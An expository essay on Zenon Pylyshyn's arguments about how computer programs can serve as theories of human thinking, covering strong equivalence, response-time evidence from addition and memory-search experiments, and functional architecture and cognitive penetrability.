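# Zenon Pylyshyn on computational complexity in artificial and human intelligence

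## Computer models of thinking in the 1970s and three meanings of complexity

Zenon Pylyshyn (1937–2022) was a Canadian cognitive scientist and philosopher who taught psychology and computer science at the University of Western Ontario. In the late 1970s he asked what it takes for a computer program to explain human thinking rather than just produce the answers a person would give. Part of his answer concerned complexity, or roughly how much work a program has to do on a problem compared with how much trouble people have with it. The main texts are a journal article, *Computational models and empirical constraints* (1978), and a book chapter, "Complexity and the Study of Artificial and Human Intelligence" (1979).

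By then researchers had been offering programs as theories for some twenty years. A computational model is a program proposed as an account of how a person, or some other system, carries out a mental task. Unlike a theory in words, it can be run, and a gap in the account tends to make the program halt or go wrong. Pylyshyn thought that building a program was also a way to find out what a task requires.

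### The General Problem Solver

From the autumn of 1955, Allen Newell made computer simulation the main tool of a lifelong effort to model the human mind, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997). This work first produced three programs, the Logic Theorist, a chess player and the General Problem Solver (GPS). Newell's chief collaborators were Herbert Simon and the programmer J. C. Shaw. Their paper *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958) makes two claims for this kind of theory, that the processes of human problem solving can be built from elementary information processes that a mechanism can carry out, and that a program built this way does solve problems. They thought this took the mystery out of the subject, because a successful problem solver needed nothing more. The result shows that problems can be solved this way, but leaves open whether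 people solve them as the program does.

GPS works by means-ends analysis. The program compares the current state of a problem with the goal, picks out a difference between them, and looks for an operation that reduces that kind of difference. If the operation cannot be applied to the current state, the program sets a subgoal of reaching a state where it can, and runs the same procedure on the subgoal.

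Suppose a program must turn the logical formula "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". R is on the left and should be on the right, so the program swaps the two halves and gets "(not-P implies Q) and R". The bracket still has "implies" where the goal has "or". A rule of logic allows "not-P implies Q" to become "P or Q", so the program applies it and gets "(P or Q) and R". It then swaps P and Q to reach the goal. The program has passed through two intermediate formulas, and a person working on the same problem might or might not have passed through them too.

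Newell and Simon drew the method from people and checked it against people, using a technique called protocol analysis. As Waterman and Newell describe it, a volunteer talks while trying to solve a problem, and the researchers transcribe the talk and infer from it how the person was processing information. (Waterman and Newell were trying to automate this inference with a program called PAS-I, which built up a description of what the volunteer knew from moment to moment.) The researchers can then compare the transcript with the problem-solving program's trace, the record of its steps. If the volunteer remarks that R is on the wrong side before saying anything about "implies", that favours a program that swaps the halves first.

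Martin Ringle, a computer scientist at Vassar College, edited the 1979 collection that included Pylyshyn's chapter. In *Psychological Studies and Artificial Intelligence* (1983), he credits the study of human problem solving with giving GPS the methods on which much subsequent work in planning and robotics was based. The technique of comparing a program's trace with what people said also remained in use after GPS. George Luger applied it to MECHO, a program for mechanics problems, and changed the program where the two differed.

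Most artificial intelligence research was not based on studies of how people think. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 owed nothing to studies of human players, and Ringle complains that even researchers who professed an interest in human data usually relied on their own intuitions about how people think. Researchers also borrowed freely from psychology's vocabulary. Ringle quotes a warning from Drew McDermott, himself an AI researcher, that a programmer who names the main loop of a program "understanding" has assumed, without showing it, that the program understands something. Many programs in the 1970s therefore had some claim to be about thinking, but researchers had no agreed test for which of them were theories of it.

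### Why the same answers are not enough

The obvious test of a computer model of thinking is whether the program behaves as people do. Many programs fail this test, but passing it does not show that a program uses the same procedure as people. As the philosopher David Buller explains in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, if one procedure produces a certain pattern of outputs from inputs, indefinitely many others produce exactly the same pattern.

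Buller's illustration comes from another philosopher, Owen Flanagan. A computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. Someone who had seen only the first five answers would guess that the machine hands back whatever number it receives, and the sixth answer would refute the guess. A rule that fits all six is

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n.

For any n from 1 to 5, one of the brackets is zero, so only the final n is left. For 6, the product of the brackets is 120 and the answer is 126. The rule predicts 727 for an input of 7 and 2,528 for 8, and we can suppose that the machine returns both. The programmer then explains that the machine's last step is to add (2n − n), not n. Testing more inputs could not have revealed this, because the two rules give the same answer for every number.

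Two processes that give the same outputs for the same inputs have weak equivalence. They have strong equivalence if they also reach those outputs by the same steps on the same representations. For the steps to count as the same, Buller requires that every intermediate state of one process have exactly one counterpart in the other, and that whenever one process moves from one state to another, the other process move between the counterparts of those states. The two rules for Flanagan's machine fail this condition because doubling n and then subtracting n puts the machine into states that have no counterpart under the shorter rule.

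Flanagan was inclined to accept both rules as genuine explanations of the machine. Buller objects that they are incompatible hypotheses about what the machine does between question and answer, and that astronomers did not keep both Ptolemy's and Copernicus's systems just because each could explain the apparent backward motion of the planets. Accepting both rules does no harm if the aim is only to predict the answers, but Buller is right that at most one can correctly describe how the machine arrives at them.

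A rule with a pointless detour can't be dropped just because a simpler one exists, since brains may take detours. Buller cites a 1966 experiment in which Saul Sternberg showed volunteers a list of one to six digits for 1.2 seconds, waited two seconds, and then asked whether a particular digit had been on the list. An efficient search of the remembered list would stop at the match, while a wasteful one would continue to the end. The two are weakly equivalent because they give the same yes or no for every list, but if the match is second on a list of six, the efficient search makes two comparisons and the wasteful one makes six. Sternberg found that people took longer over longer lists, but the position of the digit made no difference. This fits the wasteful search better, since a search that stopped at the match should have been quicker for digits near the front. (Buller also takes the result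 to show that people do not inspect the whole list at once, which is too strong, since a simultaneous check that slows down as the list grows would produce the same times.) Comparing a model's number of steps with people's times or errors in this way provides what Pylyshyn called relative complexity evidence.

Pylyshyn used arithmetic as one example of the gap between simulating and explaining. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, an essay of the late 1990s, he notes that a computer adds by binary operations that nobody learns at school, so we can learn nothing from its perfect sums about how a child adds. He also lists questions one might ask about a pocket calculator, such as why it takes longer to find the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, when it adds large and small numbers equally fast, and why it finds the logarithm of 1 especially quickly. The answers have to describe the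 calculator's method, including whether its designers stored some results in advance. These questions arise only if one records how long the calculator takes as well as the answers it gives.

### Three meanings of complexity

In this literature, "complexity" refers to three quantities: the size of a program, the number of steps it needs to solve a single problem, and the rate at which that number grows as problems get bigger. A program can score high on one and low on another, so this section treats them separately.

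A program's size and intricacy matter because people have to be able to understand a theory. A psychologist who has written a very large program that behaves intelligently may be no closer to explaining why it does. In 1978, Pylyshyn thought that extracting the theoretical principles from a large, complex program might be a "formidable" task. In a talk nine years later, *Computers and the Symbolization of Knowledge*, Pylyshyn (1987) remarked that GPS had been a very small fraction of the size of later expert systems, which encode a specialist's knowledge of a narrow field. One of these, Xcon, held about 2,500 elementary facts, and the medical program Internist supposedly held nearly a hundred times as many.

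Pylyshyn did not regard the size of these programs as bad engineering. In his view, the intervening years had shown that intelligence comes from the interaction of a very large number of parts, and that the study of cognition, unlike physics, seems to have few general and powerful laws. Programmers manage large systems by building them in layers. Someone who writes in a high-level language need not know how the hardware executes each command, and a second programmer can build on the result without knowing how the first one achieved it. Layering keeps a large system repairable, but a psychologist cannot use it to determine which parts of the program are claims about the mind and which are there only to make the program run.

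The number of steps, by contrast, depends on both the program and the problem it is working on. The GPS-style proof above took three transformations. Suppose another program compares nothing with the goal and applies every rule to every formula it has. If ten moves are open at each point, it may have to generate 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 formulas to be sure of finding a three-move proof. This program is shorter than GPS and finds a proof whenever GPS does, but it does several hundred times the work. In a passage from the 1978 article that Buller quotes, Pylyshyn proposes ranking arithmetic problems by this sort of measure, either the number of elementary operations a model needs for each or the time it takes.

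Such a count is meaningless without a definition of a single step. The example treated "swap the two halves" as one step, but a computer might take four or five, such as finding the connective, copying the left half to a spare location and moving the right half across. A primitive operation is a step that a system performs directly, without carrying out smaller computational steps. The human mind's primitive operations are part of what Pylyshyn later called its functional architecture.

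When computer scientists speak of computational complexity, they usually mean how the number of operations a task takes grows with the size of the input, as the philosopher Christopher Mole explains in *Computational Complexity* (2025). Checking 50 items one by one takes 50 steps, and a 51st item adds one more. But some questions seem to require checking combinations of items, such as whether any of 50 given numbers add up to exactly 1,000. The crudest method is to try every subset. Each number is either in or out, so 50 numbers have 2⁵⁰ subsets, or about 1.1 quadrillion, and a 51st number doubles the total.

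| Items | Steps, one by one | Steps, every subset | Time for every subset at a million steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | a thousandth of a second |
| 20 | 20 | about 1 million | 1 second |
| 30 | 30 | about 1.1 billion | 18 minutes |
| 40 | 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 50 | 50 | about 1.1 quadrillion | 36 years |

Faster hardware helps surprisingly little with larger sets. A machine a thousand times as fast gets through the subsets of 50 items in 13 days instead of 36 years, but in 36 years it can get through the subsets of only about 60 items. The program might be only a few lines long, yet its running time roughly doubles with each added item.

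The work may grow more slowly under a better method than under the crude one, so theorists also ask how fast it must grow whatever the method. Mole credits a 1965 paper by Alan Cobham with the idea that this sort of difficulty belongs to the task itself, whatever machine performs it. Theorists usually measure it by the hardest cases, because any task has easy instances if someone has looked up the answers beforehand. The calculator that quickly gives the logarithm of 1 is an example, since its speed there depends on its method and doesn't show how hard logarithms are in general.

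Cobham's idea was more than a decade old when Pylyshyn wrote, but the passages that Buller and Ringle quote from the 1978 article and the 1979 chapter are about how to count computational steps and why anyone should expect the count to match human times. Other researchers later took up the question of tractability, which is whether a theory of mind can be ruled out because its demands grow too fast.

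### Publication history

Pylyshyn's 1978 article appeared in the first issue of *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints a long "target article" with comments from other researchers and a reply from the author. His reply was titled "The A.I. debate: generality, goals and methodological parochialism".

The chapter on complexity followed a year later, on pages 23 to 56 of Ringle's collection *Philosophical perspectives in artificial intelligence* (1979). Humanities Press published the collection in New Jersey, and Harvester Press published it in Britain in a series on cognitive science. In 1981 the philosopher John Haugeland reprinted the chapter in *Mind Design*, an MIT Press anthology, between Newell and Simon's "Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry" and Marvin Minsky's "A Framework for Representing Knowledge". The anthology also contains John Searle's "Minds, Brains, and Programs"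 and McDermott's "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", the source of the warning about programs named "understanding". Pylyshyn's 1984 book *Computation and Cognition* is a separate work with a more developed theory of the mind's basic operations.

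## The argument of 1978 and 1979: what should constrain a model of the mind

If many programs can give the answers a person gives, a psychologist needs other grounds for preferring one of them. In the abstract of the 1978 article, Pylyshyn proposed two sorts: broad demands on what a program can do, and experiments that compare how it works with how people work. Buller quotes the article's description of the experiments (pp. 97–98), and Ringle quotes a passage on mental arithmetic from the 1979 chapter (pp. 51–52). The abstract and these quotations give the main steps of the argument.

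### What a program must be able to do

The broad demands are sufficiency, breadth and extendability. In the ordinary senses of these words, a program is sufficient for a task if it can do the task, broad if it can do many tasks, and extendable if a programmer can add new tasks without starting again.

Sufficiency is harder to achieve than it sounds. A psychologist can write that a reader "works out what the pronoun refers to" and appear to have explained something, but a program containing only that instruction would do nothing. Sufficiency is easy to achieve on a small enough task, though. A program that stores the answers to ten sums is sufficient for those ten, and only the demand for breadth shows how limited it is.

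Ringle's history of speech recognition shows why it matters whether a program can be extended. Early systems compared the sound of a single word with stored templates, and researchers assumed that they could handle continuous speech by adding further levels to the same systems. HEARSAY-I and other systems built for connected speech in the 1970s instead worked on several levels in parallel, using grammar, meaning and the course of the conversation as well as sound, and became fairly accurate with vocabularies of a thousand words or more. A psychologist who tested template matching only on single words might have found nothing wrong with it.

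These demands apply to programs whatever their authors' purpose. In 1978 Pylyshyn argued that the traditional line between artificial intelligence and cognitive simulation, the writing of programs to reproduce human thinking, marked little more than a difference in research style. Both groups choose the tasks they study by psychological criteria, and both have to answer to evidence. But they rank their goals differently, so they sometimes disagree about the value of laboratory data and about how much power to give up for generality. GPS was towards the general end of this trade-off, and an expert system such as Internist was towards the powerful end.

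### Three ways to compare a program with people

Intermediate state evidence concerns the stages a person passes through between question and answer. Pylyshyn, quoted by Buller, says the methods for collecting it "consist mostly of the analysis of thinking-out-loud protocols", with researchers inferring the stages the person leaves out. Newell and Simon's transcripts of people solving logic problems are an example.

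Psychologists disagreed about how far to trust such reports. Buller describes experiments from 1977 in which Nisbett and Wilson found that volunteers regularly failed to mention things that had demonstrably influenced their answers. People who had only read a description of the experiments predicted the same explanations that the volunteers gave, which suggests that the volunteers were also relying on a general idea of what influences people rather than observing their own thinking. Ericsson and Simon replied in 1980 that the finding does not extend to deliberate thinking, because someone attending to a task still has traces of the process in short-term memory and can report them at the time.

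That is a fair defence of the transcripts, but even an accurate report may be too coarse for choosing between programs. Buller imagines a volunteer who correctly says she noticed that a rule of logic applied to lines 1 and 3 of a proof. Noticing this must take several smaller steps, and two programs could carry them out quite differently while both matching her report.

Relative complexity evidence compares a model's steps with people's times or errors, and does not depend on what people can report. The psychologist ranks the same problems twice, by how much work they take in the model and by how much difficulty people have with them. The model gains support if the rankings agree and loses support if they don't.

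This comparison uses only one of the three meanings of complexity, the number of steps that a particular problem takes. Growth rates would not help much here because they describe what happens as inputs become very large. Pantsar and a co-author (2020) make this point about mental addition and argue that studying small sums requires a finer measure.

Errors turn out to be less useful than times. Buller points out that if several models reproduce a person's answers exactly, they also reproduce the person's mistakes, so the mistakes cannot favour one of them. This is true by definition, although, as the psychologist Myra Smith told Buller, rival theories are never so perfectly matched in practice. Often the difficulty is simply that people make too few mistakes. Suppes and Groen (1967), in *Some Counting Models for First Grade Performance Data on Simple Addition Facts*, gave 30 first-grade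 children sums with totals up to 5. On most problems only one or two children went wrong, and the researchers turned to response times instead. (The textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* lists error evidence as a separate kind, alongside relative complexity and intermediate states.)

Component analysis applies these methods to the parts of a task. A program that adds 47 and 38 the way schools teach it has to add 7 and 8, hold the carried 1, and then add 4, 3 and 1. A psychologist could give people each of these jobs separately and compare the results with the corresponding part of the program. Buller does not regard this as a distinct kind of evidence, because the data about each part are again reports, times and errors. That is right about the data, but the test is still stricter, because a program with one part that is too slow and another that is too fast could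 match people's times for the whole sum but would fail on both parts.

### Why the experiments come second

Pylyshyn thought these experimental methods were "relatively weak" compared with the demands for sufficiency, breadth and extendability. In the 1978 abstract, he suggested that the experimental methods may be most useful after some "top-down progress", which means starting from a whole task and finding methods adequate to it. He thought artificial intelligence research might be one source of such methods.

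Experiments choose between candidate programs, so the candidates have to come first. They are easy to produce for addition, since anyone can write half a dozen programs that add. But when Ringle surveyed the field in 1983, no program came close to understanding a text as a person does, so nobody could use reading times to choose between complete theories of understanding. A psychologist could still write a small program for a single laboratory task and adjust it until its times matched people's times. But many other small programs would probably fit the same times, and most of them would be useless for anything beyond that task.

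One piece of research on stories did follow the order Pylyshyn recommended. As Ringle recounts, the AI researcher Roger Schank introduced scripts in 1975. A script is a stored outline of a familiar kind of event, such as a visit to the dentist, with its usual characters, props and sequence of actions. Schank's group built several story-understanding programs around the idea, with a separate script for each kind of event. The programs made the idea definite enough for psychologists to test. In 1979 Bower, Black and Turner had volunteers read stories about visits to a doctor, a dentist or a chiropractor, each with some events that the others lacked. When the volunteers later tried to recall the stories, they regularly put events from one into another.

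Separate scripts could not explain these confusions, so in 1982 Schank replaced them with smaller units of memory that different kinds of event could share. A visit to the dentist and a visit to the doctor, for example, might draw on the same unit. The experiment improved the theory, but Schank's group had to work out a method for processing stories before there was a theory to improve.

This gave artificial intelligence a role in psychology even when its researchers were not interested in human data, because they might discover a method that people also use. But a program could meet all three broad demands and still work in a way that no human does, which only the experiments could reveal.

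### A worked example with three sums

Response times can distinguish between programs that give the same answers. To use our own example, suppose a child has to work out 2 + 7, 8 + 3 and 5 + 4. One method is to start at the first number and count up by the second. Another is to start at the larger number and count up by the smaller. A third method, which we can treat for now as a single step, is to look up the answer in a memorized table of sums.

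| Method | 2 + 7 | 8 + 3 | 5 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up from the first number | 7 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
| Counting up from the larger number | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
| Looking up the answer | 1 step | 1 step | 1 step |

All three methods produce 9, 11 and 9. But suppose the child takes 3.3 seconds over 2 + 7, 3.7 seconds over 8 + 3 and 4.1 seconds over 5 + 4. Only counting up from the larger number puts the sums in this order. It also fits the exact times if each count takes 0.4 seconds, and reading the sum and giving the answer take 2.5 seconds together. With the same timings, a child who counted up from the first number would have needed 5.3 seconds for 2 + 7, over a second more than for either of the other sums. Roughly equal times would have favoured the look-up method.

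Groen (1967) had already run a real experiment of this kind, reported in *An Investigation of Some Counting Algorithms for Simple Addition Problems*. The subjects were 37 first-graders from a well-off suburb of San Francisco, aged about six years and ten months on average. Once a day for five days, they answered all 55 sums of two single-digit numbers with a total of 9 or less. A projector showed each sum, and a timer recorded how long the child took to press one of ten numbered buttons. Groen treated the first day as practice and analysed only correct answers given in under ten seconds.

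Groen compared five counting methods. A child could start from zero and count out both numbers, or start from the left-hand number, the right-hand number, the smaller or the larger. For 20 of the 37 children, the times fitted counting up from the larger number best, and the fit was statistically significant at the 1 per cent level. Only one of the other 17 children had times that fitted any of the methods, and the best fit was counting from zero. The children's teachers had taught none of the five methods, so those who counted up from the larger number had apparently found the shortcut themselves.

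In the average times of those 20 children, each count added about 0.34 seconds. The model accounted for 57 per cent of the variation between sums in these averages, but only 12 to 52 per cent for individual children. The doubles were the clearest exceptions. By this method 4 + 4 takes four counts and should be one of the slowest sums, but the children solved it faster than the model predicted, as they did 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and 3 + 3.

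Groen supposed that the children had memorised the doubles, so he set the number of counts for these sums to zero. The estimated time for a count then rose to 0.41 seconds, and the share of variation explained to 76 per cent. About half the children who fitted the original model also seemed to have memorised 4 + 5 and 5 + 4. With one or other of these changes, the model fitted about three quarters of the class. This is impressive for a model with so few parts, but Groen chose the exceptions after seeing which sums were too quick, and the model still did not fit perfectly.

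The pilot study by Suppes and Groen had also supported this method, with each count taking 0.71 seconds. That result was less secure because the smaller number in their sums never exceeded 2, and special rules for adding 0 and 1 might have produced much of the pattern. Psychologists more often cite a 1972 paper by Groen and Parkman, which reports 0.41 seconds per count for young children. Groen and Parkman proposed that adults recall most answers from memory but occasionally go back to counting, which explains why some sums still take them longer.

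### The grain problem

The worked example treated looking up an answer as one step, but someone who remembers a table of sums still has to find the right entry. Suppose they run through the possible answers in order, 1, 2, 3 and so on, until they reach the one that goes with the two numbers. The search takes 9 steps for both 2 + 7 and 5 + 4, and 11 for 8 + 3. The look-up theory now predicts that 8 + 3 will be slower than the other two, whereas before it predicted no difference. In both versions people remember their sums, and the predictions differ only because we have described the remembering in more detail.

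This is an instance of what Pylyshyn called the grain problem, the difficulty of deciding how fine a model's steps should be when comparing it with human data. In the passage that Ringle quotes from the 1979 chapter, Pylyshyn also used mental arithmetic as an example. He asked whether the model's states should correspond to whole numbers, like the intermediate results one would write on paper, or to finer states, "perhaps even corresponding to the steps involved in accessing" a stored addition table. He then asked where evidence of such fine states could come from. Thinking aloud is unlikely to provide it, since people who remember that 5 and 4 make 9 can seldom describe how they found the answer.

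Pylyshyn then raised the same difficulty for relative complexity evidence. He asked "What are to count as primitive operations" when one measures the complexity of a computation, and why anyone should expect complexity on that scale to match human response times. He thought one could expect a match only by making "additional simplifying assumptions about what contributes to human response latencies". One therefore can't predict response times from a model's step count without also specifying how long the steps take and what else the person is doing.

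Groen had stated assumptions of this sort openly. He pictured the child's method as a counter that can do two things, start at a given number and go up by one. The time to start it does not depend on the number, each increase takes the same time on average however many have gone before, and the two times are independent of each other. The average time t for a sum is then

t = a + bx,

where x is the number of counts, b is the average time for one count, and a covers everything else. If children actually slow down as they count higher, then equal numbers of counts take unequal times, and a model with the right steps could give the wrong ranking.

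Some of these assumptions can be tested. For example, response times might have differed because some buttons were harder to find than others. To check this, Groen had the children press the button for a single digit on the screen, with no adding, and found that the average times for different digits varied by no more than 0.29 seconds. This is less than the time for one count, and much less than the differences between easy and hard sums.

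Steps that the model leaves out are harder to be sure about. A child who counts up from the larger number must first find out which number is larger, but Groen doesn't count this as a separate step. He cites an experiment by Moyer and Landauer in which adults took longer to judge which of two digits was smaller when the digits were close in value. If the same is true of children, 5 + 4 might be slow partly because 5 and 4 are hard to compare, and not only because it takes four counts. In Groen's data the effect appeared only in sums where the smaller number was 1, so it can't explain the overall pattern. But a more detailed model would have to include the comparison, and would predict somewhat different times.

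The choice of grain can make two different theories indistinguishable. Suppes and Groen noted that a table look-up would predict the same behaviour as counting up from the larger number, given suitable assumptions about how a person scans the table. For example, the table could have a row for each possible larger number, with the answers in order along it. For 2 + 7, the person goes straight to the row for 7, which begins 7, 8, 9, and moves two places along to 9. They make three moves for 8 + 3 and four for 5 + 4, just as they would when counting.

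If a move along the row takes as long as a count, response times cannot separate the two theories. Asking the child to think aloud might not help either, because one would expect to hear "seven, eight, nine" in both cases. To choose between the theories, a psychologist would need independent reason to believe that the mind directly performs the step of adding one, or of moving to the next entry in a stored row.

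## Fixing the mind's basic operations: Pylyshyn's later answer and its critics

The psychologist John Anderson doubted that behaviour could ever supply such a reason. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) argued that behavioural experiments could not settle a dispute over mental imagery. One side held that people who imagine a scene use an internal representation much like a picture. The other side, which included Pylyshyn and, in his earlier work, Anderson himself, held that they use propositions, or abstract statements about what the scene contains.

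### How one model can imitate another

Anderson and Pylyshyn agreed that a representation produces no behaviour until some process operates on it, so a psychologist can only test the two together. Anderson started from this premise and quoted Pylyshyn in support of it. In Anderson's scheme, a model encodes a stimulus as an internal representation, transforms that representation into others, and decodes the result into a response.

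Now take a second model that uses a different kind of representation. Suppose that a rule f translates each of the first model's representations into exactly one of the second's, and that a rule f⁻¹ translates it back. If the first model performs a transformation T, the second can perform

T* = f · T · f⁻¹,

which we read from right to left. It translates its representation back, does what the first model does, and translates the result forward again. Its decoding process also translates back and then responds as the first model would. The two models therefore give the same response to every stimulus, and they pass through corresponding states on the way.

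The second model can also imitate the first model's response times. The translations are extra work, but Anderson assumed that the second model's operations run fast enough to make up for it. He thought only knowledge of the brain could rule this out, and that psychologists did not know enough about the brain to do so. He also expected that one could usually find a simpler imitation than the formula suggests.

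His example was an experiment by Cooper and Shepard, in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or mirror-reversed. One model stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, and turns the grid in small steps until the letter is upright. The other stores a list of statements about the letter's lines, including numbers for their orientation, and changes those numbers in small steps. If each step is 10 degrees, a letter tilted by 120 degrees takes twelve steps in both models. Anderson thought that assuming small, slow changes to a number was no more arbitrary than assuming small, slow rotations.

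These models even meet Buller's condition for strong equivalence, since every state and transition in one has a counterpart in the other. They differ only in what the states represent. Anderson accepted this, thinking that psychologists should look for a model that predicts behaviour in a wide range of situations, without trying to show that no other model could do the same. Such a model can still turn out to be wrong, and evidence against it counts equally against every model that mimics it.

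Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, objected that Anderson's theorem did not support his conclusions, and criticised five fallacies in the argument. Pylyshyn replied to Anderson in 1979 with "Validating computational models: a critique of Anderson's indeterminacy of representation claim", published in *Psychological Review*, where Anderson's article had appeared.

A year later, Pylyshyn (1980) set out a general remedy in *Computation and cognition*, an article with the same main title as his 1984 book. A computational theory is ad hoc if its author can adjust it freely to fit each new set of observations. Pylyshyn therefore asked for independent evidence for both the algorithm (the procedure a person follows) and the fixed capacities on which it runs.

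This would make some imitations harder to defend. A program that can do arithmetic could subtract 120 from an angle in one step. If other experiments suggested that people also change a remembered number in one step, the list model could not take twelve steps just to match the times for rotation. But independent evidence does not refute the theorem, which applies even to a complete model of the mind, since someone could still imitate that model by translating all its basic operations. Pylyshyn's demand does offer a way to choose between the models that people have actually proposed.

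### Counting steps on a fixed architecture

*Constraining Functional Architecture*, the fifth chapter of Pylyshyn's 1984 book, addresses which steps to count. A system's functional architecture consists of the fixed primitive operations, resource limits and symbol notation within which its programs run. Pylyshyn argued that no description of a mental process is neutral, because every algorithm presupposes some architecture.

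Suppose a machine has stored the answers to the 55 sums in Groen's experiment. Alan Turing's original abstract computer keeps its symbols in a line on a tape, so it may have to pass all 55 entries to find the right one. A machine that can retrieve a symbol directly by its address can instead use hash coding, working out the address from the sum itself and going straight there. A third method halves the remaining possibilities with each comparison, so it finds any of the 55 entries in at most six comparisons. Pylyshyn pointed out that this method requires not just retrieval by address but also a basic operation for determining how the addresses are spaced, such as arithmetic on numbered addresses.

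A tape machine can imitate retrieval by address with a small program. In that case, Pylyshyn said, the look-up algorithm runs on the imitated architecture and not directly on the tape machine. An algorithm runs directly on a machine only if the machine has a primitive operation for each of the algorithm's elementary steps. So a look-up can take one step on one machine and dozens on another, and we can compare the number of steps with human times only if we have reason to think a look-up is also one step for a person.

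Newell and Simon had faced this problem in their work on thinking aloud, and Pylyshyn quoted two warnings from their 1972 book. If a model's operations are too large, the problem solving it was supposed to explain may happen inside one of them. If they are too small, the person's choices look capricious, because a larger plan determines each one. Pylyshyn agreed, but thought the term "problem solving" was too vague to mark the boundary.

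Pylyshyn proposed looking for intermediate states. An operation is not primitive if a person passes through further representations while carrying it out. Thinking-aloud reports, eye movements and hand movements can all provide evidence of such states, and mistakes can provide less direct evidence. His example was BUGGY, a model of children's subtraction that several researchers developed from errors alone. They had to postulate many very detailed rules to explain what otherwise looked like random silly mistakes. Buller was right that errors cannot separate models that already reproduce them, but a model with only a few general rules would not have reproduced these errors.

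Finding an intermediate state shows that an operation is not primitive, but failing to find one may only mean that nobody has thought of the right experiment. Pylyshyn accepted this and said that there are no necessary and sufficient conditions for an operation to be primitive. He suggested two tests that can reveal when an operation needs further analysis. One, which he called complexity equivalence, concerns the amount of computation, and the other concerns the influence of beliefs and goals. He left it as an empirical question whether the two tests would pick out the same operations.

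### Why the pattern of times matters more than the total

Pylyshyn described complexity equivalence as similar to the ordinary idea of "the same algorithm", though perhaps somewhat weaker, and linked it to measures such as reaction time. He used reaction times to decide between algorithms, assuming that time increases roughly with the amount of computation. As *The Place of Time in Cognition* explains, he did not expect a model to produce response times as part of its output. He also did not treat reaction times as direct measurements of how long each mental process lasts.

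Pylyshyn's class notes use a pocket calculator to show what calculation times can and cannot explain. If its printing is faint, the explanation is electrical or mechanical. If the last digit of an answer is sometimes off by one, the explanation may be the size of the registers that store its numbers. Register size is part of the calculator's architecture, and two calculators with quite different electronics could share it. If the calculator takes longer to calculate sines than sums, we have to describe how it calculates them.

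A second calculator might run the same program at half the speed. It would take twice as long on every problem, but it would still take longer over sines than sums and still be especially quick with the logarithm of 1. A third calculator might take exactly as long as the first to find the logarithm of 50, yet use a different method and slow down at a different rate as the numbers get larger. A match in how times vary across many problems is therefore much better evidence that two systems work alike than a match in total time on one problem.

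The same is true of people. Pylyshyn noted that reaction times depend partly on things like the strength and mass of the finger that presses the button. A heavy finger adds about the same time to every trial, so it affects the total but not the differences between easy and hard problems.

Sternberg's experiment with lists of digits relied on these differences. The position of the test digit had made no difference to people's times, which favoured a search of the whole list over one that stops at a match. Pylyshyn's notes add a comparison between the trials on which the test item was on the list and those on which it was not. If people compare the test item with one remembered item at a time, the two kinds of search need these numbers of comparisons:

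| Items on the list | Stopping at a match, item present (average) | Stopping at a match, item absent | Searching the whole list, present or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 6 | 6 |

A search that stops at a match adds half a comparison, on average, for each further item if the answer is yes, but a full comparison if the answer is no. The times for "no" should therefore rise twice as steeply as the times for "yes". Pylyshyn used an illustrative figure of 70 milliseconds for each further item on the "yes" trials, which would mean about 140 milliseconds on the "no" trials. Sternberg found that the two rose at the same rate, as they should if people search the whole list. A single time, such as 600 milliseconds for a list of four, would have fitted either search, given a suitable allowance for pressing the button. (Pylyshyn added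 that the facts are slightly more complicated and that disagreements persist.)

Anderson had thought it reasonable to assume that humans process information as efficiently as they can, and had hoped that this would narrow the choice between theories. Buller used Sternberg's result against this kind of assumption, arguing that if the brain is wasteful even in searching a short list, the waste should compound in more elaborate procedures built from such searches.

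Buller is right that we cannot presume efficiency, but searching the whole list may not waste time. Suppose each comparison takes 40 milliseconds, and checking whether it found a match takes another 100. On a list of six, a search that stops at the match has to check after every comparison, so it takes an average of 3.5 × 140 = 490 milliseconds when the digit is present. A search of the whole list can make all six comparisons and check once at the end, which takes only 6 × 40 + 100 = 340 milliseconds. We can't tell whether a procedure is efficient without knowing how long each basic operation takes, so Sternberg's result gives little reason to expect that larger procedures waste time.

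### Cognitive penetrability

A regular pattern of response times may reflect what people know rather than their cognitive architecture. Pylyshyn's second test, cognitive penetrability, is meant to separate the two. A process is cognitively penetrable if what a person knows or wants can influence it in a rational way. Pylyshyn held that the functions of the architecture must be impenetrable.

His reason was that the architecture has to be a "fixed point" in the explanation. If a psychologist explains a change in behaviour by a change in someone's beliefs, the basic operations that act on those beliefs must stay the same. If the operations changed in a way that made sense only given the person's beliefs, they would need a psychological explanation too. Pylyshyn allowed that physical or biochemical conditions might alter the architecture, since such changes do not depend on what the person believes.

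The test applies well to Groen's children. A child who learns to start counting from the larger number will take much less time to add 2 + 7 but no less to add 8 + 3. The choice of counting method is therefore penetrable and belongs to the child's program. The step of adding one might still be part of the architecture, provided it stays the same when the child changes method.

Pylyshyn applied the test to one of Stephen Kosslyn's imagery experiments. Volunteers memorised a map, pictured it, and focused on one place. When Kosslyn named another place, they pressed a button as soon as they could "see" it in the image. The further apart the two places were, the longer this took. Most researchers concluded that mental images are laid out in some kind of space, which would be a fact about the mind's architecture.

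Pylyshyn's group ran a different version in which they gave volunteers a real map with lights at the various places, where switching one light on switched the others off. The volunteers then imagined the map and pressed a button when they could see the newly lit place. This time, response time was unrelated to distance. Pylyshyn concluded that people in the original experiment had taken longer over longer distances because they knew what it is like to scan a real picture and assumed they were supposed to imagine doing so.

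The result shows that people do not have to cross an imagined map at a steady speed, but it is less clear whether it shows how they do the original task. A defender of spatial images could say that the lights led people to form a fresh image of each place instead of moving their attention across a single image. On this account, the new instructions changed the program but not the architecture. Pylyshyn's explanation seems simpler, but we would need to know what the volunteers were doing in each version to decide between the two.

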